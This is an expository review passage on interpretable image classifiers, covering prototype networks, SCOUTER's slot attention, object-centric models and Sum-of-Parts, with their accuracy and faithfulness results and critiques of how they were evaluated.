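Chen and colleagues inspected the patches nearest to each prototype and reported that each prototype's patches generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. Later researchers replaced this inspection with scores, which they could compute because annotators had marked the position of the beak, the wings and other parts in every photograph in the standard bird dataset.

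Nauta and colleagues (2023), who designed the later prototype network PIP-Net, introduced *purity*, the share of a prototype's ten best-matching training patches that contain the same body part. Huang and colleagues (2023) introduced *consistency* and *stability*. Consistency measures how reliably a prototype's highlighted region contains the same part across the test photographs. Stability measures how often the region stays on the same part despite noise added to the photograph.

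Purity is the easiest of these measures to score well on. If a prototype's ten best matches are all beaks, its purity is 100%, even if it matches a beak in only half of the test photographs. Users see the ordinary matches as well as the best ones, so consistency is closer to what they need.

Schlinge and colleagues made the broadest comparison, training ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool (in which species share prototypes) on four datasets and applying 22 measures. Consistency was low for all three networks. A prototype often seemed to show one clear thing in a single photograph, but it usually corresponded to several across the test set. They concluded that ProtoPNet had mainly learned mixtures of low-level properties such as colour and general shape. They could hardly guess what the prototypes stood for on animal photographs labelled with visible attributes, even attributes as plain as a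 zebra's stripes.

They also counted the active prototypes in each photograph, defined as those whose similarity was more than a tenth of the highest. For ProtoPNet on birds, the average was 1,348 out of 2,000. This is partly because the similarity score falls slowly with distance. In the worked example, even the branch scores 0.75, about a fifth of the best match. The final weights are sparse, and each species uses about 14 prototypes on average. The sum for one species is therefore short enough to read, but a full explanation of why that species scored higher than the other 199 would be too long.

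Chen and colleagues suggested deleting prototypes that match the background. When Schlinge and colleagues did so, accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%, and they inferred that the background prototypes had been contributing to the predictions. That inference is weak, because the drop is smaller than the variation between training runs. There is stronger evidence that the deletion didn't work as intended, since it removed only about 108 prototypes and the rest overlapped with the background about as much as before.

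The training set-up was not ideal for any of the networks. ProtoPNet and ProtoPool scored 5 to 10% below their published accuracies on birds and cars, and PIP-Net scored 8% below. PIP-Net also used a grid of 7 by 7 cells instead of the 28 by 28 its designers had used. Better training might produce cleaner prototypes.

Schlinge and colleagues chart the consistency scores without listing them, but Meinert and colleagues, largely the same team, report 48.3% for PIP-Net, 47.1% for ProtoPNet and 31.3% for ProtoPool in similar runs on birds. Consistency scores from different papers are not comparable, because they depend heavily on the set-up. When Meinert and colleagues stopped cropping the photographs to the bird, ProtoPNet's consistency rose to 63.9%, although its accuracy fell by five points and more than half of the highlighted area was background.

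### Training patches to keep their prototype

PIP-Net addresses the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues found between how ProtoPNet measures similarity and how people judge it. It treats each number in a cell of the feature map as the score of one prototype, rather than storing prototype vectors. A softmax turns the scores in each cell into shares that add up to 1, so one prototype's share can rise only if others fall. The network takes each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image and adds these up with weights that cannot be negative. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, likens this to a scoring sheet on which a prototype can only add points.

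PIP-Net's training introduces an alignment term. The network receives two altered versions of the same photograph, for instance with different colours, and learns to assign corresponding patches to the same prototype. The penalty for a patch is −log(z′·z″), where z′ and z″ are its lists of shares in the two versions. With two prototypes, a patch that has shares of 0.9 and 0.1 in both versions gives a product of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and a penalty of 0.20. If the shares swap in the second version, the product is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. The network could avoid the penalty by assigning every patch to one prototype, so another term requires each prototype to appear somewhere in every batch of training images.

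PIP-Net was the most accurate network in Schlinge and colleagues' comparison, with 74.0% on birds against ProtoPNet's 70.2%. Only 68 of its prototypes were active in a typical photograph. It was also the least affected by noise, blur, compression and changes of colour. This is expected because the alignment term trains the network to ignore such changes, but it is still an improvement on the failure that Hoffmann and colleagues described.

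PIP-Net's prototypes were not much more like parts than ProtoPNet's. Their consistency was only about one point higher, and 62% of the area they highlighted lay on the background, against 26% for ProtoPNet. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) shows a PIP-Net prototype that combines throats and heads of different colours. The alignment term teaches the network that two versions of one patch belong together, but not whether a throat in one photograph belongs with a head in another.

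Baniecki and Biecek trained PIP-Nets on images of skin lesions and bone X-rays, then tested them on photographs of birds. The networks treated about 65% of the birds as familiar input and never abstained, although PIP-Net's designers had intended it to abstain on unfamiliar images. Baniecki and Biecek also showed that an attacker who controls training can make a PIP-Net change its diagnosis without the reason appearing in its explanation.

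### Choosing the regions first

ProtoMask, a network by Meinert and colleagues, compares prototypes with parts of the image that it has processed separately. A segmentation network, SAM 2, first outlines regions of the photograph. ProtoMask then cuts out a rectangle around each region, enlarges it, and passes it through the backbone separately. Each rectangle yields one list of features, and from there the network works like ProtoPNet. A prototype can respond only to what is inside the rectangle, so the drawing step can no longer mark the wrong part of the bird.

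| Network (birds) | Accuracy (%) | Consistency (%) | Share of highlighted area on background (%) | Share of the bird highlighted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 68.6 | 47.1 | 25.8 | 10.1 |
| ProtoPool | 67.7 | 31.3 | 72.8 | 3.7 |
| PIP-Net | 74.4 | 48.3 | 62.2 | 5.0 |
| ProtoMask | 73.0 | 6.1 | 29.6 | 42.6 |

ProtoMask was more accurate than ProtoPNet on birds and dogs but slightly less accurate on cars. Its consistency was by far the lowest. Meinert and colleagues attribute this to the segmentation, since SAM 2 outlined the same part in only about 9% of the photographs of a species. With a different segmentation network, accuracy on birds dropped to 60.1%. The design establishes where the evidence came from, but a region that covers over 40% of the bird is too large to count as a part, and the next photograph may have no matching region.

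*Beyond Patches* (Alehdaghi, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) introduces PCMNet, a network that learns the image regions itself. It assigns each position in the feature map to one of a few parts or to a remainder. It then clusters the features of each part within each class and scores new images by their similarity to the cluster centres. When Alehdaghi and colleagues hid the region corresponding to the strongest concept, PCMNet lost accuracy more gradually than ProtoPNet and PIP-Net. They attribute this to PCMNet's larger regions, which leave the network other parts to rely on.

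PCMNet also feeds the remainder, which includes the background, into the class score to keep useful details that fit no prototype. This may help accuracy, but no prototype explains that share of the score, and the Guide Labs coverage condition would require its size to be reported. Alehdaghi and colleagues report better "consistency" and "stability" than earlier networks, but they define these terms differently from earlier work. Their consistency compares the lists of active concepts for images of the same class, and their stability compares concepts learned from different subsets of the data, so neither measures whether a prototype stays on one body part.

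### Keeping prototypes from collapsing

When a species has ten prototypes, several often represent the same conspicuous region rather than different parts such as the head and wing. This failure, known as prototype collapse, causes the explanation to list the same piece of evidence several times.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that ordinary training causes a class's prototypes to become alike. Late in training, the features of each class tend to converge towards their average, an effect called neural collapse. If every patch of a species had the same features, the best position for all ten prototypes would be that one point. Earlier designs added a penalty for similar prototypes, but the training goal of classifying correctly can outweigh it. Real networks approach full collapse without reaching it, so the argument explains why prototypes tend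 to become alike but does not prove that they must do so in every network.

Their network, AMP, makes complete collapse impossible. It requires the prototypes of a class to have length 1 and to be perpendicular to one another, and it restores this property after every training step. With two numbers per feature, the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are allowed, while (1, 0) twice is not. The score for a class is

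σ₁ × (best match with prototype 1)² + σ₂ × (best match with prototype 2)² + …

where a match is the product of a patch's features with the prototype, and each σ is a weight that cannot be negative. Training can set a σ to exactly zero, which removes the prototype, so a simple class can have fewer prototypes than a complicated one. Most bird photographs ended up with three active prototypes.

Making prototypes perpendicular guarantees that they differ in feature space, but they could still respond to the same place in the photograph, one to its colour and another to its texture. To separate them in the photograph, Jia and colleagues add two penalties, one for prototypes that respond over a wide area and one for prototypes whose regions overlap.

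In Jia and colleagues' tests on birds with one common backbone, AMP reached 88.4% accuracy, against 84.0% for ProtoPNet and 89.2% for the best opaque network. The interpretability scores improved on both datasets:

| Dataset | Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ProtoPNet | 56.0 | 42.0 |
| Birds | AMP | 76.8 | 49.2 |
| Cars | ProtoPNet | 26.5 | 69.6 |
| Cars | AMP | 50.2 | 76.4 |

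The geometric rule accounts for much of the gain. Without it, accuracy on birds fell to 85.2% and consistency to 65.0. Removing just the overlap penalty lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points and consistency by 2.2 points. Of all the redesigns, this one has the best evidence that its prototypes stay on the same body part. Noise is still a problem, because a stability of 49.2 on birds means that a prototype moved to a different part about half the time.

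Whereas ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the features of a real patch, AMP leaves the prototype unchanged and displays the training patch with the strongest response. That patch is only an example of what the prototype responds to, and its features may differ from the prototype. AMP's score also squares each match, so features that point in exactly the opposite direction to a prototype score as highly as features that match it.

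## SCOUTER, which explains a class by what its slot attends to

SCOUTER, an image classifier from Osaka University, gives each class a slot, a vector that gathers features from the image. Unlike ProtoPNet, it stores no examples. A class's score is the sum of the features its slot has gathered, and the explanation is a map of where in the image those features came from.

### How slots divide up an image

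SCOUTER adapts slot attention, a method that Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* to split a scene into objects without object labels. A handful of slots start from random values and then go through three rounds of updates, in which they gather features from the backbone's feature map. With xᵢ for the features at location i and sⱼ for slot j, one round consists of four steps:

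1. Compute how well each location matches each slot: mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ)·q(sⱼ) / √D
2. Divide each location among the slots: aᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(mᵢₗ), where the sum runs over all slots l
3. Average the features that each slot receives: uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ·v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ
4. Update the slot: sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

Here k, q and v are learned linear maps that produce lists of D numbers, and the GRU is a small network that combines the old slot with the new features. Another small network can then refine the result.

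The second step is a softmax over slots, so a slot can gain more of a location only if the other slots lose some of it. Researchers describe this by saying that slots compete. Suppose two slots divide three locations, of which two are on a red ball and one is on a blue cube. The match scores in this example are invented.

| Location | Match with slot A | Match with slot B | Share of slot A | Share of slot B |
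|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the ball | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Edge of the ball | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Cube | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Slot A's shares add up to 1.73, so 93% of its new content comes from the ball and 7% from the cube. Slot B takes 69% of its content from the cube. Slot A should match the ball even better in the next round. Locatello and colleagues saw this kind of improvement in their scenes, where some slots covered parts of several objects after one round but single objects after two.

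During training, a decoder rebuilds the image from the slots, using each slot to draw one part. All slots share the same learned maps and starting distribution, so any slot can hold any object. Locatello and colleagues suggested that people could inspect the attention weights to see how a network had divided its input, but cautioned that using the weights to explain predictions needed more work.

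### One slot for each class

Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *SCOUTER*, turned slot attention into a classifier. Slots are no longer interchangeable, because each belongs to one class and has its own learned parameters. After three rounds of updates, the score for class c is

score(c) = Σᵢ a_c(i) × t(i)

where a_c(i) is the attention of the class's slot to location i, and t(i) is the sum of the feature values at that location. These values cannot be negative. No further layer sits between the attention and the score.

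SCOUTER computes attention by applying a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, to each match score separately, whereas the original method applies a softmax over slots. With the match scores in the table above, the middle of the ball would get 0.88 from slot A and 0.50 from slot B, and raising one value would leave the other unchanged. The slots don't compete for locations, which suits classification because one part of an image can be evidence for several classes. On handwritten digits, the slot for "6" gave some attention to the lower half of a 5. The classes still compete for the final answer, because training applies a softmax to their scores.

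The class score is exactly the sum over locations of the attention a_c(i) times the feature total t(i), but the map shows only the attention. A bright location with a small feature total therefore contributes little to the score. Li and colleagues also stretch the small grid of attention values to the size of the photograph, so a bright spot may be in the wrong place for the same reason ProtoPNet's boxes may be.

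A less obvious problem is that t(i) is the same for every class, so only the attention distinguishes one class from another. The attention depends on two small neural networks and on a slot that has already gathered features from the whole image in earlier rounds. In principle, a slot could recognise a dog from its head, then attend to the grass and score just as high. The explanation would then be degenerate, meaning that it encodes the answer but is unrelated to how the network reached it. The formula doesn't rule this out, so tests are needed to show whether it happens.

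### Reasons for and against a class

In the version described so far, attention can only raise a score, so the map shows evidence for a class. To get evidence against a class, Li and colleagues train another network with all the scores multiplied by −1. This network still predicts the class with the highest score, which is now the one closest to zero. The slot of the correct class therefore learns to attend to almost nothing, and the slots of the other classes learn to attend to whatever rules those classes out.

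In the invented example below, both networks classify a handwritten 7. The digit's corner is evidence for "7", and its horizontal stroke is evidence against "1".

| Part of the image | Feature total | Positive network, slot "7" | Positive network, slot "1" | Negative network, slot "7" | Negative network, slot "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-right corner | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Horizontal stroke | 3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
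| Background | 1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Class score | | 4.2 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −3.2 |

Both networks classify the image as "7", but they have different parameters and may classify other images differently. The map of the horizontal stroke explains only why the negative network rejected "1". A doctor who uses the positive network for a diagnosis therefore cannot use the negative network's map to explain why the positive network ruled out a disease.

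Li and colleagues also control how much of the image a slot highlights by adding λ times the sum of attention values over every class and location to the classification loss. A larger λ penalizes attention more, so the network has to rely on less of the image. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, raising λ from 1 to 10 reduced the positive network's average highlighted area from 0.156 to 0.048, with no clear effect on accuracy.

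The penalty can also change which evidence a network uses. A negative network with a small λ rejected "cock" for a photograph of a hen because of the feathers on its neck, while one with a larger λ used the wattle, the flap of skin below the beak. Each map may be correct for its network, but the size of the highlighted region depends on the developer's choice of λ as well as on the photograph.

The attended area depended on how similar a class was to the correct one. In the positive network, it averaged 0.048 for the correct class, 0.026 for very similar classes and 0.004 for dissimilar ones. The negative network showed the reverse pattern, with larger areas for classes that were easier to rule out.

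### Accuracy and comparisons with Grad-CAM

Li and colleagues compared SCOUTER with ordinary classifiers built on the same backbones. On 100 ImageNet classes, the positive network reached 79.9% accuracy with the smallest backbone, against 80.8% for the ordinary classifier, and 82.4% against 81.6% with the middle one. On 100 bird species, it was 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary classifier across all three backbones. It correctly classified every eye image in the test set as normal or showing glaucoma, but the ordinary classifier already reached 98.6%.

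The SCOUTER paper then compares explanations from different methods on the 100 ImageNet classes. The table includes Grad-CAM and two methods, extremal perturbation and I-GOS, that search for small regions that change the output most when altered. The first score is the share of the highlighting that falls inside a box drawn around the object.

| Explanation | Share inside the box (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
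|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.776 | 0.719 | 0.502 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.894 | 0.712 | 0.521 |
| I-GOS | 0.847 | 0.684 | 0.302 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 3 | 0.849 | 0.765 | 0.142 |
| SCOUTER, λ = 10 | 0.926 | 0.765 | 0.271 |

The deletion score is good evidence against the worst case, in which a slot recognises a dog from its head but highlights the grass. Removing the grass would hardly affect the model's confidence in its prediction, but removing the pixels SCOUTER highlighted lowered it quickly. The share of the highlighting that falls inside the bounding box measures only how plausible the explanation looks.

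The table is weaker evidence that SCOUTER's explanations are better than Grad-CAM's. The post-hoc methods explained the ordinary classifier, while SCOUTER's maps explained SCOUTER, so the scores come from two different networks. If SCOUTER is more sensitive to missing pixels, it will get a better deletion score even if its maps are no better. Running Grad-CAM on the SCOUTER network would have separated the quality of the maps from the sensitivity of the network.

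The negative explanations were less consistent. With λ = 1 their deletion score was 0.197, far better than the 0.728 of a negative version of Grad-CAM, but with λ = 10 it rose to 0.733 and the advantage disappeared.

SCOUTER's main practical limit was the number of classes. With more than 100 classes, training became unstable and often failed, although some runs matched the ordinary classifier with up to about 400. Li and colleagues suggested that with many classes it is hard to find evidence that appears in every image of one class and in no other class. They recommended SCOUTER only for small and medium-sized datasets.

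### E-SCOUTER and a thousand classes

Much of the same team later found a simpler cause. In *Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues attribute the failures to excessive attention values, and their network, E-SCOUTER, divides each attention value by the slot's total plus 1:

ā_c(i) = a_c(i) / (Σₗ a_c(l) + 1)

The sum is over the locations l. A slot's total attention now stays below 1 however many locations it highlights, so the locations compete for the slot's attention. In the original slot attention, the slots compete for locations instead.

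With this change, training stayed stable up to all 1,000 ImageNet classes. With a ResNet-50 backbone, the positive network reached 76.0% accuracy, the negative network 75.2% and an ordinary classifier 75.5%. On 200 bird species, the ordinary classifier still did better, with 78.5% against 77.3% for the positive network and 75.4% for the negative one. Wang and colleagues think consistent evidence is hard to find there because the species are similar and each has few photographs.

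The normalisation has the same drawback as weights that always add up to 1. When the attention on one location is removed, the normalised attention on the others rises, so subtracting that location's contribution from the old score doesn't give the new one.

The large advantage on the deletion test also shrank. On ImageNet, E-SCOUTER with λ = 10 scored 0.118 and Grad-CAM 0.131. E-SCOUTER's insertion score was slightly lower than Grad-CAM's (0.680 against 0.684), and its maps changed more when the researchers added slight noise to the image. The scores are not directly comparable with those from the 2020 test, which used a different backbone and number of classes, but SCOUTER's early lead clearly depended on the set-up. Wang and colleagues also compared the old and new designs on 200 classes. E-SCOUTER's maps were more stable and scored better on insertion, while the original did slightly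 better on deletion and on the share inside the object.

In chest X-rays, only 25% of E-SCOUTER's highlighting fell inside the regions that annotators had marked as diseased, but that was better than the 19% for Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, on an ordinary classifier. The rest of E-SCOUTER's highlighting could be useful context, an irrelevant shortcut or imprecision in the map.

### Whether slots match objects

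A SCOUTER slot stands for a class, so the slot for "penguin" may cover every penguin in a photograph. The original slots were meant to hold one object each. If they did, an explanation could name the objects that led to a prediction, which people would probably find easier to check than a heat map.

Researchers usually test this by comparing slots with segmentation masks, which mark the pixels of each object. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the slots and masks agree on which pairs of pixels belong together. Random grouping scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. Researchers often leave out background pixels, so the index doesn't penalise a slot for spilling over an object's edge onto the background. Overlap scores do penalise it. If an object has 100 pixels, and a slot covers 80 of them and 40 others, the score is 80 shared pixels divided by 140 combined pixels, or 0.57.

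Locatello and colleagues reported an adjusted Rand index of 98.8% for the decoder's masks on CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six simple shapes. The attention weights, which an explanation would use, scored 78.0% in a different experiment, where the network predicted the properties of up to ten objects. On one dataset of flat shapes, the score was 91.3% in colour and 69.4% with white shapes on black, so the slots seem to have relied partly on colour.

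*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared newer slot methods with ready-made segmentation networks on harder scenes made from 3D scans of real objects. The Movi-E scenes contain 11 to 23 objects each.

| Method | Adjusted Rand index without background (%) | Mean best overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SlotDiffusion (slots) | 67.6 | 26.4 |
| FT-Dinosaur (slots) | 71.1 | 29.9 |
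| HQES (segmentation) | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM (segmentation) | 84.7 | 69.7 |

The segmentation networks had not trained on these scenes, but they had learned from segmentation masks, which slot methods don't use. Rubinstein and colleagues reply that there is no good reason to avoid masks now that such networks are available. They are right for anyone who needs objects as the units of an explanation. The comparison is weaker evidence about whether networks can discover objects unaided, which was part of the original purpose.

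A model that separates the objects in an image must still choose which one to base its answer on. To stop the network from relying on the background, Rubinstein and colleagues cut each object out of a photograph and classified one of the cut-outs. On ImageNet-9, where the backgrounds are misleading, accuracy was 91.9% on the uncut photographs, 95.2% when they used the correct label to pick the cut-out, and 88.6% when they used the classifiers' certainty.

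A slot whose mask fits an object well may still lack information about that object. Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, tested this by training a language model to use slots as input and asking it questions about photographs. With only seven slots per image, the language model did fairly well. On one set of questions, it answered 53.9% correctly with the best slots, compared with 57.8% with the 196 patch features of DINOv2, a strong general-purpose backbone, and 38.2% with random noise. The gap was wider on questions designed to prevent guessing from the text alone.

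Methods with better masks did not reliably produce more useful slots. FT-Dinosaur had the best overlap of four methods but the fewest correct answers, and the rank correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.2. Four methods are too few to establish a negative relationship. In a test of eight methods on another dataset, the correlation was weakly positive, at 0.35 or 0.50 depending on the language model.

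Singh and colleagues gave each correct answer credit according to how well the slots' masks overlapped the objects in the question, and gave wrong answers no credit. With one language model, the best method scored 39.2%, but its score fell to 13.9% when they counted only the slots with the most influence on the answer. The information about an object was often in a slot whose mask lay elsewhere, or was spread over several slots. A picture of the most influential slot's mask could therefore mislead a reader about what the answer was based on.

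Singh and colleagues measured influence with gradients, itself a post-hoc method, so some of the drop may come from measurement error. A different gradient method gave even lower scores but ranked the slot methods similarly. The results also concern slots that a separate language model had learned to use, so they don't directly test SCOUTER, where the class score is a sum over the slot's own attention.

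### Taking objects from a detector

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) presents a model that takes its objects from a pretrained detector instead of learning slots. The detector draws boxes around likely objects, and the model discards boxes that are too small, too large, uncertain or nearly identical to another box. A second pretrained network, SpLiCE, describes the whole image and each cropped object with a short list of weighted words. A linear layer then predicts the class from these words, which makes this a concept bottleneck model, one that predicts from named concepts.

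Its developers tested it on COCOLogic, their dataset of everyday photographs. The ten classes depend on combinations and counts of objects, such as "Pair of Pets". A model that described only the whole image reached 58.8% accuracy, or 60.0% when it could use as many active concepts as the object-based model. Adding individual objects to the description raised accuracy to 68.8% with the detector Mask R-CNN and to 62.4% with SAM. Mask R-CNN had trained on the object categories that define the classes, so the smaller gain with SAM better indicates how the design would perform on unfamiliar objects. On a dataset of scenes, such as deserts and mountains, adding objects raised accuracy by only about half a point.

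Combining the descriptions of several objects can hide which words belong to which object. Suppose one crop yields "dog" and "white" and another yields "car" and "red". Once the lists are added together, the reader can't tell whether the dog or the car was red. Keeping a separate list for each object avoids this, but the linear layer then needs far more inputs, and accuracy was generally lower than with adding the lists or taking the highest value for each word. The words can also be wrong, especially for small objects, because SpLiCE describes an enlarged crop with little detail. The linear layer's sum is still exact even then, but it may include words for things that aren't in the photograph.

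## Sum-of-Parts, which predicts from learned groups of features

ProtoPNet and SCOUTER assign parts of an image to learned units after the backbone has run, when the features at each location may already contain information from elsewhere in the image. Sum-of-Parts forms its groups of patches before running the backbone. For each of up to 20 groups, it blacks out the rest of the image and runs the backbone on what remains. Each group's output therefore depends only on the patches in that group and on how the network selected them. Weiqiu You and colleagues, computer scientists and physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, presented the current version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025.

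### Why scores for single features fail

Earlier networks of this kind used groups that their designers fixed in advance. A neural additive model gives every input feature its own small network and adds up the outputs, so each group is a single feature. BagNet does the same with fixed patches of an image. Such networks tend to be less accurate than ordinary ones, which You et al. attribute to features that matter only in combination.

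Suppose the function p = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ has inputs that can each be 0 or 1, all three inputs are 1, and each has a score for its contribution. We can test the scores by setting some inputs to 1 and the rest to 0, then comparing the value of p with the sum of the scores for the inputs set to 1. The total insertion error is the sum of the gaps between these two values over every possible subset of inputs.

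| Inputs switched on | Value of p | Sum of the best single-feature scores (0, 1 and 0) | Sum for groups {1,2} and {2,3}, worth 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 2 | 1 | 2 |

No single-feature scores can match every row. Switching on one input alone leaves p at 0, so all three scores would have to be 0, but then the scores for inputs 1 and 2 could not add up to 1. The best single-feature scores have a total error of 2. The two groups match every row because a group counts only when all its members are on.

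You and colleagues prove a lower bound for larger versions of this function, in which each of the two terms multiplies many inputs and some inputs appear in both. They write the smallest possible total error as a linear program, a type of optimization problem with a paired "dual" problem. Any valid solution to the dual gives a number that the error cannot fall below. They compute these bounds for up to 20 inputs, and the bounds grow roughly exponentially. This growth is only conjectured to continue beyond 20 inputs.

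The total error grows exponentially, but so does the number of subsets, so the average error can still be small. With 18 inputs, giving every input a score of zero produces a total error of 128 across 262,144 subsets, an average of about 0.0005. The bound for deletion is more serious. If p is the product of all its inputs, removing any of them changes the output from 1 to 0, so the scores in every subset would have to add up to 1. For 20 inputs, the curve that You and colleagues fitted gives an average error of about 0.18 per subset, which is large for a function whose output is 0 or 1.

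The positive result is that, for any polynomial whose terms use m different sets of features, m groups are enough for zero insertion and deletion error. Each group contains one of those sets, and its contribution is the value of the terms that use that set.

The proof shows that suitable groups exist, but not that training will find them or that m will be small. For a photo classifier, m could be enormous. Sum-of-Parts also differs from the construction in the proof because its weights add up to 1, so it averages the groups' outputs. If the backbone were p itself, the groups {1,2} and {2,3} would each give 1, and their weighted average would be 1 instead of the correct answer, 2. The theorems give a good reason to use groups, but only experiments can show whether Sum-of-Parts finds useful ones.

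### How the network forms and weighs its groups

For ImageNet, the backbone is a vision transformer that cuts each photograph into 196 patches. The group generator starts as a copy of most of this backbone, with an attention layer on top. For each of 20 evenly spaced patches, the attention layer scores how strongly that patch relates to every patch in the image. The generator blurs each set of scores slightly so that neighbouring patches tend to stay together. It then keeps the top 20% of patches, about 39, as a group, which can overlap with other groups.

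Sum-of-Parts forms new groups for each image, so group 3 in one photograph has no particular connection with group 3 in another. The groups have no stored picture or name that could mislead the reader, but the reader has to interpret them again for each image. A ProtoPNet prototype, by contrast, is the same for every photograph, so a person can study it once and recognise it later.

The backbone then makes a separate prediction from each masked photograph. Training never changes this backbone, so the method can use any existing network that training signals can pass through. Finally, a group selector compares the backbone's summary of each masked photograph with the class in question and turns the matches into weights. It uses sparsemax, a function that resembles softmax but sets weak entries to exactly zero. In this invented example, the class is "beagle":

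| Group | Match with the class | Weight | Backbone's output for "beagle" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.0 | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Body | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 |
| Grass | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The score is 4.4. With softmax, the weights would be 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12, and the reader would have to consider the grass as well.

In one of You and colleagues' examples, from an earlier version of the network, the first group in a photograph of a goldfish had a weight of 0.340 and a prediction of "hen". Two other groups, which contained most of the fish, had weights of 0.185 and 0.155 and predictions of "goldfish". An ordinary heat map would not show that about a third of the weight went to a part of the picture that the backbone classified as a hen.

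The training data contain class labels but no object outlines. Choosing the top 20% of patches is an all-or-nothing step, so training cannot adjust it directly. Sum-of-Parts therefore multiplies each group's output during training by the attention on its chosen patches minus the attention on the rest. If the chosen patches hold 0.7 of the attention, the factor is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. When a group's prediction helps, training raises the factor by moving more attention onto those patches.

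### Results on photographs

You and colleagues tested the network on ImageNet-S, a set of ImageNet photographs with outlines of the objects. To compare it with post-hoc explainers such as SHAP, they turned each explainer into a predictor by keeping the 20% of patches it scored highest, blacking out the rest, and running the same backbone on the result. They also included FRESH, which predicts from a single selected subset of the input.

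| Source of the groups | Error (%) | Overlap with the object | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (backbone on the full image) | 9.7 | – | – | – |
| Sum-of-Parts | 26.7 | 0.630 | 0.930 | 0.109 |
| SHAP | 30.6 | 0.391 | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| LIME | 32.7 | 0.360 | 0.859 | 0.476 |
| FullGrad (a gradient method) | 44.8 | 0.511 | 0.805 | 0.430 |
| BagNet | 50.1 | 0.314 | 0.626 | 0.595 |
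| FRESH | 53.7 | 0.464 | 0.759 | 0.417 |

Sum-of-Parts has the best score in every column, but it makes nearly three times as many errors as its own backbone. This 17-percentage-point loss in accuracy is far larger than the losses Chen and colleagues reported for ProtoPNet or Li and colleagues for SCOUTER. A hospital that already had the backbone would lose a lot of accuracy to get the explanation.

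The lead over SHAP is also uncertain, because the reported uncertainties of 1.7 points for Sum-of-Parts and 2.7 for SHAP make their ranges overlap. SHAP's predictor also uses one group covering a fifth of the photograph, while Sum-of-Parts can combine 20 groups that may cover all of it. When You and colleagues varied the number of groups, accuracy stopped improving at five. The error with two groups was 6 points higher than with five, which puts it at around 33%, slightly worse than SHAP with one group.

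Some of the competitors had further disadvantages. LIME, SHAP and several other explainers could run the backbone only 20 times per image, the same number that Sum-of-Parts uses. This equalises the computation, but LIME's estimates improve with more runs, and Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. FRESH normally trains a second network on the selected parts, but here it had to use the frozen backbone. BagNet has a different and older type of backbone, so its 50.1% error doesn't isolate the effect of fixed patches.

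The Sum-of-Parts paper adapts the insertion and deletion tests because a patch may belong to several groups. It grows or shrinks all the groups together, in steps of 10% of the image, and measures the probability of the predicted class relative to its value on the full input. In the deletion test it gives wrong predictions the worst possible score, which favours the more accurate models. The explanations being compared also come from different predictors, as in the SCOUTER comparison.

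The deletion result held up well when You and colleagues used patches in random colours instead of black, with Sum-of-Parts scoring 0.106 and SHAP 0.524. The insertion advantage vanished, at 0.910 against 0.909. They warn that the deletion test rewards models that depend on few features, whether or not their explanations are more faithful.

The overlap score of 0.630 is the best evidence that the groups correspond to something people recognise, because the network was never trained on outlines. The score doesn't show that people can use the groups. In a separate test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the groups for four classes and guessed which class the model had predicted. With 100 images and three workers for each, the differences between most methods were too small to tell which was best.

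You and colleagues also tried using the groups for debugging. On average, 64.9% of a group lay on the object when the prediction was correct and 57.3% when it was wrong. This fits the idea that relying on the background causes mistakes, but photographs with small or partly hidden objects would produce the same pattern, because they are harder to classify and contain more background. The other methods showed a similar difference.

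### Text and maps of the universe

The advantage was smaller on MultiRC, a reading test in which the model reads a passage and a question and predicts whether a proposed answer is correct. The backbone language model, BERT, had an error of 31.8%. Sum-of-Parts had an error of 36.6%, the same as a single group of words chosen with the post-hoc method RISE, and FRESH had an error of 38.6%. Overlap with the words human annotators had marked was 0.176 for both Sum-of-Parts and FRESH and 0.177 for LIME.

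In the two removal tests on this dataset, Sum-of-Parts had the best insertion score of all the methods (1.018) but the worst deletion score (0.949, against 0.710 for FRESH). You et al. suggest that the groups compensate for one another, which would make each group nearly sufficient but none necessary.

The third dataset, CosmoGrid, contains simulated maps of matter in the universe, from which the network estimates two physical quantities. The mean squared error was 0.025 for Sum-of-Parts, 0.028 for SHAP's group and 0.009 for the backbone. Sum-of-Parts was again the best of the explainable models, by a small margin, but its error was again nearly three times that of the network it started from.

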